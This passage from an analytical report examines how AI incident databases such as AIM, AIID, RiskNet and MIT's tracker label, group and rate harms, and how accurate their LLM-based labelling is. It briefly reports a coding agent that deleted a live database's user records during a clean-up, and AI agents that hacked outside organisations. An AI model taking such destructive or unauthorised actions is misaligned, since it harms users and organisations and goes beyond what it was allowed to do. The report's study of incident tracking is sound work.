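Listing the investor's warning as a hazard is harder to defend. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has invested in Anthropic, called for strict safeguards and a moratorium on training advanced AI. Even if the development of advanced AI is a circumstance that could lead to harm, it was already one before he spoke, and if he repeats the warning next month, AIM may well list another hazard. The late November entries included separate hazards for warnings by the Pope, the head of Germany's financial regulator and a Bank of Japan official, and for a JP Morgan forecast of job losses. If AIM counts these, its hazard total depends partly on how often prominent people talk about AI.

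None of the 12 hazards in the early December sample was a near miss like the Waymo car that narrowly avoided a toddler. Five were about the fear that AI would break encryption, and three were warnings from public figures. The sample is small and the encryption news was unusual, but anyone using AIM's hazards to count near misses would first need to check how many qualify.

AIM labels failed or threatened attacks inconsistently. It labeled the foiled Taiwanese scam an incident. But the Iranian video depicting drone strikes on the headquarters of Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX was labeled a hazard because no strikes had taken place. In both cases, someone used AI-made images against a target and the main harm didn't happen. The OECD's definition supports the reasoning in the Iranian case.

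The LLM also sometimes treats a plan as if it had been carried out. The SAP entry describes layoffs that the company was only considering, but the explanation refers to harm to employees through job losses. The JP Morgan forecast also concerned future job losses, and AIM labelled it a hazard.

The chip-smuggling entry is the clearest error. It concerns officials who deny accusations that they obstructed investigations into illegal exports of Nvidia's chips to China. AIM's explanation treats the chips as AI systems, but the OECD defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce outputs, which a chip alone does not do. The laws covered by the incident definition also concern fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, not export controls. On the same day, AIM labelled another story about alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips a hazard.

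Stories about export controls on AI models show a related problem. The OECD's *US Considers Export Controls on Advanced AI Models to Prevent Misuse* (2024) covers a proposal to restrict exports. The explanation in its entry is that the article is mainly about policy and no harm has occurred, so it is a hazard. The OECD's *U.S. Export Controls on Anthropic's AI Model Disrupt South Korea's Cybersecurity Collaboration* (2026) gets the same label because South Korea could suffer from losing access to the model. The definition requires that an AI system's development, use or malfunction could lead to harm, but here the danger comes from not having the system. In both cases the LLM seems to have defaulted to "hazard" for worrying news about AI in which nobody has yet been hurt.

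Only two of the eight entries labelled "incident" in the early December sample clearly report a particular harmful event: the Vietnamese copyright case and a South Korean student who used AI to cheat in school exams. Two describe patterns of crime across a country. Another two are mainly about official responses, namely Chinese rules on insider trading and a planned European Commission investigation of AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. The remaining two are the foiled scam and the chip-smuggling accusations. Not all of these six are labelling errors, since the patterns of crime fit the OECD's definition and the agents' attacks did real harm. But a researcher who wants a list of separate harmful events can't get one just by selecting the entries labelled "incident".

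### How accurate is AIM?

The OECD published performance figures only for the older RoBERTa classifier, which had a precision of 89% and a recall of 90%. The OECD's methodology page gives neither figure for the LLMs that have labelled events since November 2024, and there seems to be no published outside test of them.

Those figures come from a test with 245 examples of AI incidents and 94 examples of other things. Since 72% of the examples were incidents, a program that flagged everything would have had a precision of 72% and a recall of 100%. The published figures imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 27 of the 94 other examples, or 29%. Event Registry had chosen these to resemble incidents, so the rate on ordinary news was surely much lower, but we can't use the test to estimate that rate or the number of false alarms among AIM's older entries.

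Some indirect evidence about the current system comes from Mengesha and colleagues, who used AIM's data in the spring of 2026, when AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. They found that its filters also let in stories that combine many cases, articles explaining a pattern, and accounts of potential vulnerabilities, but they don't estimate how common these are.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to American investors. They took AIM's entries as of September 2026 and used an LLM to screen them again rather than relying on AIM's labels. They kept only entries in which harm had occurred and an AI system had contributed to it. They instructed the LLM to reject spyware, ordinary malware and general IT failures unless the summary described AI as part of how they worked, presumably because AIM contains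 such cases.

After this screening and the removal of duplicates, 6,129 incidents from AIM remained, at least a third fewer than the 9,218 or more entries AIM had labelled as incidents by then. Allmendinger and colleagues also merged entries about the same event and assigned incidents already in AIID or AIAAIC to those databases, so the drop doesn't mean that a third of AIM's incident labels are wrong. They don't report how many entries failed the screening, and the second LLM will have made mistakes too.

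AIM's precision would be fairly easy to measure directly. Two people could label 400 randomly chosen entries, settle their disagreements, and estimate it to within about five percentage points. Recall would take more work, because the missed cases are among the roughly 970 events that AIM discards each day. If one in 100 discarded events was an incident or hazard, reading 2,000 of them would turn up about 20. That would be enough for a rough estimate, but only the OECD and Event Registry are likely to have the discarded events.

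## Grouping reports of the same incident

In December 2018, a robot in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent. One headline reported that 54 workers needed treatment, and another that 24 went to hospital. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) uses these articles as an example of one incident with several reports. A monitor that treats them as two incidents overstates the harm. But the Waymo cars that stopped on rail tracks in Phoenix and San Diego were two separate incidents, and a monitor that merges them because the stories are similar misses one.

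RiskNet's software groups 264,776 reports of concrete events into 54,386 incidents, about one for every five reports. With so much merging, small changes to the grouping rules can change the total by thousands. Grouping errors can make the count too high or too low, as *Scheming in the wild* (2026) acknowledges about its own grouping of posts on X.

### Searching for similar incidents

AIID's editors decide whether a report belongs to an existing incident, but in 2022 they gained a search tool that suggests candidates. *Using AI to Connect AI Incidents* (Broce, Olson and Scott-Hakanson, 2022) describes the tool, which uses Longformer, a language model for long documents, to turn roughly the first 2,000 words of a new report into an embedding. Each incident also has an embedding, which is the average of its existing reports' embeddings. The tool lists the incidents whose embeddings have the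 highest cosine similarity to the new report's.

To test the tool, Broce and colleagues left out one report at a time and checked whether the tool matched it to the correct incident, which it did about 94% of the time. It was less accurate with short texts, and they suspected that it was biased against incidents with few reports. The database had about 1,600 reports at the time. By May 2026 it had 6,173 (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*), so the tool would now have to distinguish the correct incident from many more similar ones.

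Russo and colleagues ran a larger test on 815 incidents and 3,805 reports from October 2024. They trained several models on three-quarters of the reports and tested them on 475 others. For each test report, a model ranked all the incidents by similarity. The table gives the share of test reports for which the right incident ranked in the top three, five or ten.

| Method | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
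|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 58.4% | 62.3% | 66.6% |
| Best embedding model, titles only | 77.2% | 80.8% | 85.5% |
| Best embedding model, titles and full text | 98.2% | 98.7% | 99.0% |

An editor who looks at three suggestions from the best model will nearly always see the right incident. Keyword search does much worse because journalists can describe the same event in different words.

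The test was probably easier than real use, though. Russo and colleagues seem to have divided the data by report rather than by incident, so the model had usually trained on other articles about the same incident. Zhang and colleagues warn against this and recommend keeping all reports of an incident in the same split.

A bigger limitation is that every report in both tests had a correct match in the database. The tests therefore measure how well a model finds the right incident when there is one, but not how well it recognises that a report describes a new incident. A model that ranks incidents always puts one first, even when none of them is right. An editor can reject all the suggestions, but an automated monitor needs another step to decide whether to merge the report with an existing incident.

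### How AIM groups events

AIM uses OpenAI's o3-mini to decide whether to merge reports, comparing each new event with the ten existing entries whose summaries are most similar. Ten candidates are probably enough, since Russo and colleagues gained only 0.3 percentage points by going from five to ten. However, AIM has about 24 times as many entries as their test had incidents. The OECD's methodology page gives no error rate for o3-mini's decisions.

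This comparison could in principle link an event to news of a lawsuit that appears after AIM's four-day window. But AIM writes an entry's summary when it first adds the entry, so o3-mini would compare a summary of, say, a crash with a summary of a court case. Given the OECD's warning about late articles, the comparison presumably often fails to link them.

The grouping can also fail for entries from the same day. On 4 December 2026, AIM listed one hazard about a "Bitcoin Market Crash" and another about a "Bitcoin Sell-Off". Both entries attribute Bitcoin's fall below $50,000 to fears that AI could break its cryptography. One also mentions quantum computing and $420 million leaving a BlackRock fund, while the other mentions warnings from US authorities. The summaries are so similar that each should be among the other's ten nearest entries. o3-mini may have taken the extra details as signs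 of different events, or AIM may have received both entries in the same daily run and compared them only with older ones.

Three more hazards on the OECD's list from 4 and 5 December concern the same fear about encryption: Google and Mozilla dropped an encryption standard, regulators urged banks to upgrade, and Binance launched a $10 million fund. Different organisations did different things, so these aren't duplicates in the ordinary sense. But AIID's editors attach responses to the event that prompted them, and under that rule all five hazards could be a single entry.

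### RiskNet's method

RiskNet's software has to group far more reports without an editor. Comparing every pair of reports would take about 35 billion comparisons, so the software first searches for likely matches in two ways. One search compares embeddings of the full articles, and the other compares embeddings of details that an LLM extracted earlier, such as the main actor, the AI system, the cause and the outcome. The second search helps when two articles about the same crash have very different background material. Each search returns the 150 nearest reports, so a report has at most 300 candidates.

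A classifier then estimates the probability that each candidate pair describes the same incident. It has two parts:

- A simple part checks whether the reports agree on seven categories, including the type and severity of harm, and measures how similar they are in ten text fields, such as the actor and the cause. It gives each of these a weight and adds them up to get a score, $w$.
- A small neural network takes the embeddings of the ten text fields and looks for more complicated patterns. It produces a second score, $d$.

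The probability of a match is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w + d)}}$$

so a high score from either part makes a match more likely. Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier on pairs of reports from AIID and AIAAIC, with three non-matching pairs for each matching one. They chose non-matching pairs that the searches had ranked highly, so that the classifier would learn to separate similar incidents.

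The classifier's listed inputs don't include the date or place of the event, although the LLM extracts both. The classifier can use them only if they also appear in a text field, such as the description of what happened. The two Waymo incidents involve the same company and system and have nearly the same outcome, so without a date or city the classifier could easily mistake them for one incident.

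The last step turns matching pairs into groups. Suppose report A describes the Waymo car in Phoenix, report C describes the one in San Diego, and report B is a feature article that discusses both. The classifier matches A with B and B with C, but correctly rejects A with C. If the software merges all reports connected by a chain of matches, it puts all three in one group and counts two incidents as one. Any other report that matches C would also join the group, along with everything that matches that report.

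Zhang and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments and got a single group of more than 260,000 reports. If they used the same 264,776 reports as in the final dataset, fewer than 5,000 reports were outside that group, so RiskNet would have had fewer than 5,000 incidents.

They therefore adopted complete linkage, a stricter rule under which a report can join a group only if it matches every report already there. B can now join A or C, but not both, so the software correctly counts two incidents. However, the stricter rule overcounts when A, B and C all describe Phoenix and the classifier misses only the match between A and C. It counts two incidents, whereas chained merging would count one.

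### How much RiskNet overcounts

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 351 incidents that the editors of AIID and AIAAIC had already grouped by hand.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Precision on pairs | 0.506 |
| Recall on pairs | 0.822 |
| Cluster F1 | 0.895 |
| Real incidents | 351 |
| Groups that the software made | 476 |

Only about half of the classifier's 14,959 matches were right. The roughly 7,400 false matches help to explain why chained merging went so badly. They occurred partly because the software accepts a match at a probability of just 0.20. Zhang and colleagues also report 96.3% accuracy on pairs, but this is uninformative because so few pairs really match that a classifier that rejected every pair would have scored about 96.2%.

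The groups are much better than the pairs because complete linkage discards many false matches. To calculate cluster F1, Zhang and colleagues pair each real incident with at most one of the software's groups, choosing the pairing that gives the highest total score. An incident's score is twice the number of reports it shares with its group, divided by the number of reports in the incident plus the number in the group. Cluster F1 is the average of these scores over the real incidents.

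The software overcounted incidents despite a good F1 of 0.895. If it splits an incident with ten reports into a group of nine and a group of one, the incident still scores 18/19, or 0.95, but is counted twice. Over the whole test, the software made 476 groups for 351 incidents, an overcount of 36%. This is a net figure, since any wrong merges would have offset some of the splits.

Incidents with more reports are more likely to split, because more pairs have to match. If the classifier recognised each true pair independently with a probability of 0.822, an incident with three reports would stay whole 56% of the time, and one with five reports only 14%. In practice the mistakes probably cluster on a few unusual articles, so the real percentages should be higher. Still, extra coverage of the same incidents could raise RiskNet's count.

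The search limit may also split the most heavily covered incidents into several groups. RiskNet's largest group has 151 reports, exactly one more than the 150 neighbours that each search returns, though this could be a coincidence. Zhang and colleagues chose the limit partly because incidents in AIID and AIAAIC rarely have more than 40 or 50 reports, but news feeds can contain many more articles about a famous case.

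If the test's overcount applied to the whole dataset, RiskNet's 54,386 groups would represent about 40,000 incidents. The true figure could be lower, because the software splits larger incidents more, and groups in the full dataset average 4.9 reports, compared with 3.5 per incident in the collection used for the test. It could also be higher, because a large news collection contains many more similar events that the software could merge by mistake.

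Allmendinger and colleagues deliberately accept some overcounting in their newer method, which combines AIID, AIAAIC and AIM. They first join records that share an AIID number or a web address. They then look for similarly worded records dated within 45 days of each other, and an LLM divides these into incidents. Their prompt tells the LLM to keep records apart when unsure, because a missed merge only leaves a duplicate, but "a wrong merge erases an incident". As a further safeguard for AIID and AIAAIC records, the LLM merges two of them only if it judges them the same in at least two of three runs. Accepting duplicates makes sense for a database, where someone can remove them later, but it is less helpful for an unbiased count because it pushes the total up.

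### Where one incident ends

People can disagree about what counts as a single incident, so better software wouldn't settle every case. Suppose a gang uses one cloned voice to call 500 pensioners, and local newspapers report on 20 of the victims. Atherton and McGregor allow editors to record a coordinated campaign as one incident if it has the same actors, tools, targets and objective. They usually prefer separate incidents when sources document distinct victims, dates or places, and they also let editors record both the whole campaign and its parts. The gang's calls could therefore be recorded as 1, 20 or 21 incidents. Editors aren't supposed to open a record for every call just to multiply entries, but they have to judge which records are useful.

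If 20 unrelated criminals had made the calls, there would be 20 incidents, and the news stories might look almost the same. Allmendinger and colleagues tell their LLM to treat the same harm by different actors as separate incidents. But journalists often don't know who the scammers are, so neither an editor nor an LLM can always tell whether the calls came from one gang or from 20 unrelated criminals.

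Products that fail repeatedly cause a similar problem. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, consider facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints. If every misidentification of a Palestinian became public, a separate record for each would overwhelm the editors. They propose calling the later cases "variants" of the first, with numbers such as 100.1 and 100.2 under incident 100. A variant must involve the same system, similar causes and similar harms. This saves the editors work, but anyone who counts only the main numbers will see one incident, however many people the system misidentifies. It also helps little with scams, because Atherton and McGregor advise against using variants when the AI system is unknown.

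Lawsuits are easier to group in principle. AIID's editors attach a lawsuit to the original harm, and if a class action reveals an older problem, they date the incident from the first documented harm rather than the filing. This rule is harder to automate. Allmendinger and colleagues follow it too, but because of their 45-day limit, the LLM may never compare a lawsuit with a crash from the year before unless the records share an identifier or a web address.

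Some harms have no clear beginning or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues point out that it is unclear when the algorithm came into use, or when the harm ended for families whose children went into foster care. Each family could be a separate incident, but AIID has one record for the whole scandal. It also has one record for an American investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. If some of those crashes also have their own records, the database counts them twice.

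Statistics are the most extreme case. AIM's entry on AI-assisted fraud in Brazil cites estimated losses of up to 57.8 billion reais a year and refers to millions of victims. It counts as one incident, the same as AIM's entry on a Vietnamese fabric seller who copied a designer's work. Under AIID's current rules, the Brazilian estimate would not count as an incident at all, because AIID classifies aggregate claims without identifiable events as issues. AIID used to be less strict. In 2024 Paeth and colleagues wrote that it chose to index harms to society as a whole. Their example was an incident in which YouTube reportedly recommended videos about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. Some of AIID's older incidents might therefore count only as issues if submitted today.

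## Classifying the type and severity of harm

AIM counts AI-assisted fraud across Brazil as one incident, the same as a fabric seller copying a design. To tell such cases apart, a monitor has to label each incident with its cause, type of harm and severity. People can then count deaths separately from copyright disputes, or check whether fraud is growing faster than other harms.

AIID hosts several labelling schemes, on the assumption that reasonable people will classify the same incident differently. But according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), nobody had applied any of them to the whole database. MIT's tracker uses LLMs to do this. The schemes have also had little testing on real cases. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) lists three that their developers tested on 39, 41 and about 100 incidents, respectively.

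### The label schemes

MIT developed two of the schemes for its AI Risk Repository, a collection of risks that researchers have described. One of them, the causal taxonomy, records whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. Each of these three fields also has an "other" option.

The domain taxonomy has seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harms; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. These divide into 24 subdomains, such as "fraud, scams and targeted manipulation" under malicious actors.

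The domains describe kinds of risk, so they don't show how many people died or how much money was lost. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) therefore added a severity scale based on work by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. An LLM rates each incident from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) for each of ten kinds of harm, such as physical harm, financial loss and privacy infringement. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* now has 13 kinds, including psychological harm. Mylius doesn't claim that a 3 for financial loss is as bad as a 3 for physical harm, so adding the ratings together makes little sense.

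The risk levels in the EU AI Act apply to AI systems, not to harms that have occurred. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes them as abstract judgments that legislators made in advance. The Act prohibits some practices as an unacceptable risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that whether other systems are "high-risk" depends on where people use them rather than on how they work. The high-risk areas include education, employment and law enforcement. Most of the rest are "minimal risk". MIT and RiskNet also use a "limited risk" level for systems with lighter transparency duties, but *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) points out that this term has no legal definition.

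A case from July 2026 shows how the schemes work together. According to the AI Incident Database, a software engineer asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to generate sample data for local testing. The agent ran the project's tests and then started a clean-up that deleted all the user records. The test database's address pointed to the live database, so the deleted records were real. The table gives the labels that seem to fit best and some defensible alternatives.

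| Scheme | Best label | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Causal: entity | AI | Human, because the test address was wrong |
| Causal: intent | Unintentional | – |
| Causal: timing | Post-deployment | – |
| Domain | AI system safety, failures and limitations | – |
| Subdomain | Lack of capability or robustness | AI pursuing goals that conflict with its user's |
| Severity | Low for property damage and financial loss, negligible for the rest | Higher if there was no backup |
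| EU risk level | Minimal | Limited, because the agent interacts with a person |

Here a "minimal-risk" system destroyed somebody's data. In contrast, the Amazon recruiting tool that ranked women lower (AIID Incident 37) would be high-risk under the Act because it was for hiring, no matter how many women it affected. A rise in "high-risk" incidents therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the harms are getting worse.

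AIM has its own labels for the type of harm, the people affected and the AI system's autonomy. These can describe an event accurately without showing how much AI contributed to it. In June 2026, for example, the OECD listed the indictment of a former American football player for murder. Prosecutors had presented evidence that he consulted ChatGPT about an unresponsive person. AIM gave the harm type as "Physical (death)", so its count of deaths would include this one, although nobody alleges that ChatGPT killed the victim. The entry's "severity" field contains only "AI incident", which doesn't distinguish a death from a less serious harm such as a copied fabric design.

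### MIT's pilot study

A few small studies have tested how well LLMs apply such labels. In *Advancing AI Incidents Classification*, Chen, Do and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 classify 17 incidents from AIID and compared its labels with their own. GPT-4 sometimes invented categories until they gave it step-by-step instructions, and worked examples brought its answers closer to theirs.

In June 2026 MIT published a pilot study of the method behind its tracker. The researchers chose ten incidents from AIID, one from each of the seven domains and one more from each of the three most common domains. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports separately and labelled each incident, using the same instructions as the LLMs and no outside information. They then discussed their differences and agreed on a label for each rating.

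The reviewers often disagreed before this discussion. Their quadratic weighted kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for EU risk level. MIT used the reviewers' initial agreement as the human baseline and scored eight models against the consensus. The models were Anthropic's Sonnet 4 (which the tracker used at the time), Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5; Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 3 Flash Preview; OpenAI's GPT 5.2; and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5.

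| Taxonomy | Ratings per reviewer | Models' results with the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harm severity | 100 | Several beat the human baseline, most clearly Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 |
| Causal | 30 | All eight beat the baseline |
| Domain | 10 | Most were near the baseline |
| Subdomain | 10 | Some fell short by about one incident |
| EU risk level | 10 | Four of the eight scored below chance |

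Four models scored below chance on EU risk level: Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. To improve the results, the researchers had Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations, especially where the models disagreed with the consensus, and propose five clarifications to the prompt. They tested each clarification separately, then all together. With the combined prompt, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human baseline on all five taxonomies. It was also the most consistent model, giving the same label in repeated runs 94% of the time, compared with 69% for Haiku 4.5.

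MIT concluded that LLMs have "comparable accuracy to the human baseline" and are a viable way to expand the tracker.

### Does the pilot support that conclusion?

The comparison probably favours the models, because MIT scored them against the consensus but scored the reviewers against each other. A consensus should contain fewer mistakes than one person's first attempt, so it is easier to agree with.

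Suppose a label has two possible values, and each reviewer independently gets it right 80% of the time. Two reviewers will agree on 68% of incidents, with both right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. If their consensus is right 90% of the time, a model that is right 75% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent of theirs, will agree with the consensus on 70% of incidents. The model beats the human baseline of 68%, even though it is less accurate than either reviewer.

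Scoring each reviewer against the consensus wouldn't solve this, because the reviewers wrote the consensus and would have an unfair advantage. It would be better to compare the model with each reviewer's original labels, which MIT already has.

Mengesha and colleagues made this kind of comparison on a narrower task. People and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged whether incidents matched a specific question about injuries and damage caused by self-driving vehicles or about chatbots and self-harm. The table shows the average Cohen's kappa, which also corrects for chance agreement but treats all disagreements as equally serious.

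| Judgment | Two people | LLM and a person |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles: full match | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Vehicles: right kind of harm | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Chatbots: full match | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Chatbots: right people or conversations | 0.51 | 0.41 |

The LLM agreed with people on the overall decision more than they agreed with each other, which supports MIT's conclusion. But it was much worse at recognising the right kind of harm on the vehicle question. Each question had only three or four human raters, and Mengesha and colleagues warn that one person's perfect agreement with the LLM on chatbots may mean that the LLM's labels leaked. Without that person, the LLM's average on the full match would fall from 0.81 to about 0.75, still above the human figure.

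The EU risk level result has a further problem, since MIT developed the new prompt on the same ten incidents that it used for the final score. Choosing the best of several prompts on ten incidents would inflate the score by chance alone. If six prompts each had a 60% chance of getting any given incident right, and their mistakes were independent, the best would get at least eight out of ten about two-thirds of the time. Real prompts make overlapping mistakes, which reduces this effect, but MIT also wrote its clarifications in response to errors on these particular incidents. MIT recognises the problem and plans to set aside a separate group of incidents for later checks. The good results on severity, domain and causal labels came from the original prompt, so this criticism doesn't apply to them.

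Ten incidents is also a small sample. If a model matches the consensus on eight of them, its true rate of agreement could be from about 44% to 97%, so MIT treats differences of one or two incidents as noise.

Severity has more ratings, but the two experts reached a kappa of only 0.31. They often rated the same harm differently, so a model can match them and still be unreliable. Kappa may be low partly because most of the 100 ratings are "negligible", since few incidents involve all ten kinds of harm, and a few disagreements can then lower it a lot. Either way, a small rise in average severity on the tracker could easily come from the labelling.

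Earlier spot-checks also found errors in severity ratings. Mylius estimated in 2025 that the LLM's rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents. A two-point error can turn a 2 into a 4, which the tracker's charts count as severe. He had already tried to reduce such errors by having the LLM rate severity in a separate step, using a structured list of harms without the original reports' commentary.

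By late 2026 the company Arcola AI was running the tracker's labelling for about 1,600 incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says the labels agree with the experts' consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, and it promises an article about this. But its *How is AI harming us?* also cautions that nobody has completed a systematic validation study. The June pilot tested only the original ten kinds of harm, so it can't show how well the LLMs rate the three newest.

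### RiskNet's larger benchmark

Zhang and colleagues tested similar labels on far more incidents, 2,285 in total. An LLM first labelled each incident from five news summaries. Two experts then independently reviewed and corrected the labels, and a third settled disagreements. The experts' kappa was 0.74, but it would probably have been lower if they had labelled the incidents from scratch, because experts who both leave an LLM's doubtful label unchanged count as agreeing.

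Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two models (trained them further on labelled examples) using 80% of these incidents, and tested them on the remaining 20%. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B, which they then used to label all of RiskNet's incidents. Accuracy is the share of decisions that were right. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, and the F1 figures here are apparently averages over the classes.

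| Label | Accuracy, prompt only | Accuracy, fine-tuned | F1, prompt only | F1, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Intent | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Timing | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| EU risk level | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Domain | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Subdomain | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.37 |

EU risk level was difficult to classify here too. Every model got between 50% and 54% of the incidents right, and fine-tuning barely helped. If the error rate is the same across the whole dataset, about 25,000 of RiskNet's 54,386 incidents are labelled with the wrong risk level.

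One reason may be that news articles often leave out what a system was designed to do. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) gave a model structured descriptions of each system's field, input data and intended use. The model achieved an F1 of 0.87 for prohibited systems and 0.85 for high-risk ones, though the descriptions may also have been clearer-cut than real incidents. It had trouble separating limited from minimal risk because the Act doesn't clearly define either. A monitor might do better to record the system's use, such as hiring or policing, and derive the legal risk level from that.

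Fine-tuning helped much more with subdomains. With only a prompt, Qwen3-14B made about 3.6 mistakes per incident across RiskNet's 25 subdomains, counting both wrong and missing labels. Fine-tuning reduced this to 1.6. Some of the gain may come from learning how many labels the experts usually gave, rather than from understanding the incidents better. Still, collecting a few thousand labelled examples seems worthwhile for a monitor that uses such fine categories.

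### Why high accuracy can mislead

In the table above, timing has an accuracy of 0.94 but an F1 of only 0.34. This can happen when nearly all incidents belong to one class. Suppose 940 of 1,000 incidents happened after deployment, 40 before it, and 20 are "other". A program that always answers "post-deployment" is right 94% of the time.

F1 is calculated for each class as

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

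For "post-deployment", the program's precision is 0.94 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.97. Its F1 for each of the other two classes is 0, because it never correctly identifies an incident in either. Macro-F1 is the average of the three scores, 0.32, and gives a class with 20 incidents the same weight as a class with 940.

RiskNet's chosen model is hardly better than this program at classifying timing. After fine-tuning, the larger Qwen3-32B had slightly lower accuracy (0.93) but a higher F1 (0.58), so it must have been much better at recognising the rare classes. Zhang and colleagues may have preferred the smaller model because it did better on domains, subdomains and EU risk level. RiskNet's timing labels are unreliable for finding harms that happened before deployment, such as injuries during testing.

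The high accuracy for subdomains is misleading for a similar reason. The model makes 25 yes-or-no decisions about each incident, and the right answer is nearly always "no". If the average incident has 1.5 subdomains, a program that never assigned any would have an accuracy of 0.94, slightly better than the fine-tuned model.

Rare classes are also easy to overcount, just as rare incidents are in a news feed. In an overview of its tracker, the MIT AI Risk Initiative put 3% of incidents in the "unacceptable" class. If 48 of 1,600 incidents belong there, and an LLM finds them all but wrongly adds 3% of the others, the count nearly doubles to 95. In MIT's pilot, 43% of the errors on EU risk level were too high and 57% too low. Even roughly balanced errors like these may not cancel out for a class this small, because far more incidents can move into it than out of it. Intent is easier to count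 because the classes are nearly equal, with 51% of incidents labelled intentional.

### Using disagreement between models

People can't check every label, so it would help to know which ones are most likely to be wrong. One approach is to ask several models to label the same incident and see whether they agree. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, did this with 6,639 incidents. They wanted to compare the incidents with an expert ranking of LLM risks from OWASP, an organisation known for its lists of software security risks. Most of the incidents came from public databases of software vulnerabilities, but 342 came from AIAAIC.

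Three models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) separately assigned each incident to one of 20 risks or marked it as out of scope. Lambros and Wilson then grouped the incidents by whether all three models agreed, two agreed, or none agreed, and treated these groups as levels of confidence.

Precision varied widely between labels. It was 93% for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, but 13% for weaknesses in vector and embedding systems. About one in eight incidents with the latter label belonged there. The models often confused this category with data poisoning, which is closely related.

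A reviewer, who was also an author of the project, labelled 1,200 incidents without seeing the models' answers. These labels differed from the models' consensus about three-quarters of the time. After seeing the models' votes, the reviewer made a final decision on each incident and overruled the consensus on 553 of them, or 46%. The reviewer must therefore have switched to the models' answer on at least about 350 incidents. These switches may have corrected the reviewer's mistakes, or the votes may simply have swayed the reviewer. An LLM's labels could also have swayed RiskNet's experts, who saw them before giving their own.

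Because the reviewer overruled so many labels, agreement between models is more useful for choosing what to check first than for choosing what to leave unchecked. Models with similar training can make the same mistake. Lambros and Wilson have published the models' votes and the reviewer's labels, so others can test how much more often unanimous labels were right than split ones.

Disagreement can also be a sign that the categories overlap. A deepfake video that spreads political lies could count as misinformation, as the use of AI as a weapon, or as an attack through images and sound. Lambros and Wilson think that neither people nor models can reliably separate these three. This affects the results. Misinformation ranked second by number of incidents, while the experts ranked it thirteenth, and some of its incidents could as easily have been counted under the other two risks.

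*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) classified each incident three times and kept the categories that appeared at least twice. This should remove some random variation, but it won't correct the labels if the model misapplies a category every time. For the same reason, Opus 4.6's 94% consistency in MIT's pilot is weak evidence that its labels were right.

Where the error rates are known, researchers can correct the totals without fixing each label:

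$$\text{true count} \approx \text{labelled count} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

If a model puts 100 incidents in a category with 13% precision, about 13 belong there. If it also finds only half of the real cases, the true count is about 26. Lambros and Wilson used a more elaborate version of this correction that also carries the uncertainty through to the final ranking. But all 323 direct precision checks were on security incidents, so they had to rely on assumptions for the AIAAIC cases, which are the most like those in AIM and AIID.

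### Harms that the labels hide

Even accurate labels are of little use to someone whose question doesn't match the categories. In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) tried to find harms to American workers in the August 2024 versions of AIM and AIID.

The only relevant label in AIM was "workers", which identifies a group of affected people. Searching by this label returned 600 incidents from the previous 19 months, with 6,744 news reports. The label covered both people whose jobs AI had changed or replaced and people who build AI systems, such as engineers under pressure at AI companies. A union researcher would have had to separate the two groups by hand. AIM marked 35% of the incidents with this label as future threats, compared with 25% of all its incidents.

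AIID had no filter for workers. Ledford downloaded its 721 incidents, searched the reports for seven terms, and read the matches. He judged that 57 of the matching incidents, fewer than half, were about harm to workers. The table shows four of the terms.

| Search term | Incidents matched | About harm to workers | Precision | Share of the 57 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 6 | 6 | 100% | 11% |
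| Workplace | 37 | 22 | 59% | 39% |
| Hiring | 44 | 21 | 48% | 37% |
| Compensation | 33 | 11 | 33% | 19% |

Each search term found fewer than two-fifths of the 57 incidents, and all seven may have missed others. The total also depends on Ledford's definition. He left out errors in unemployment benefits, for example, because they happen outside the workplace.

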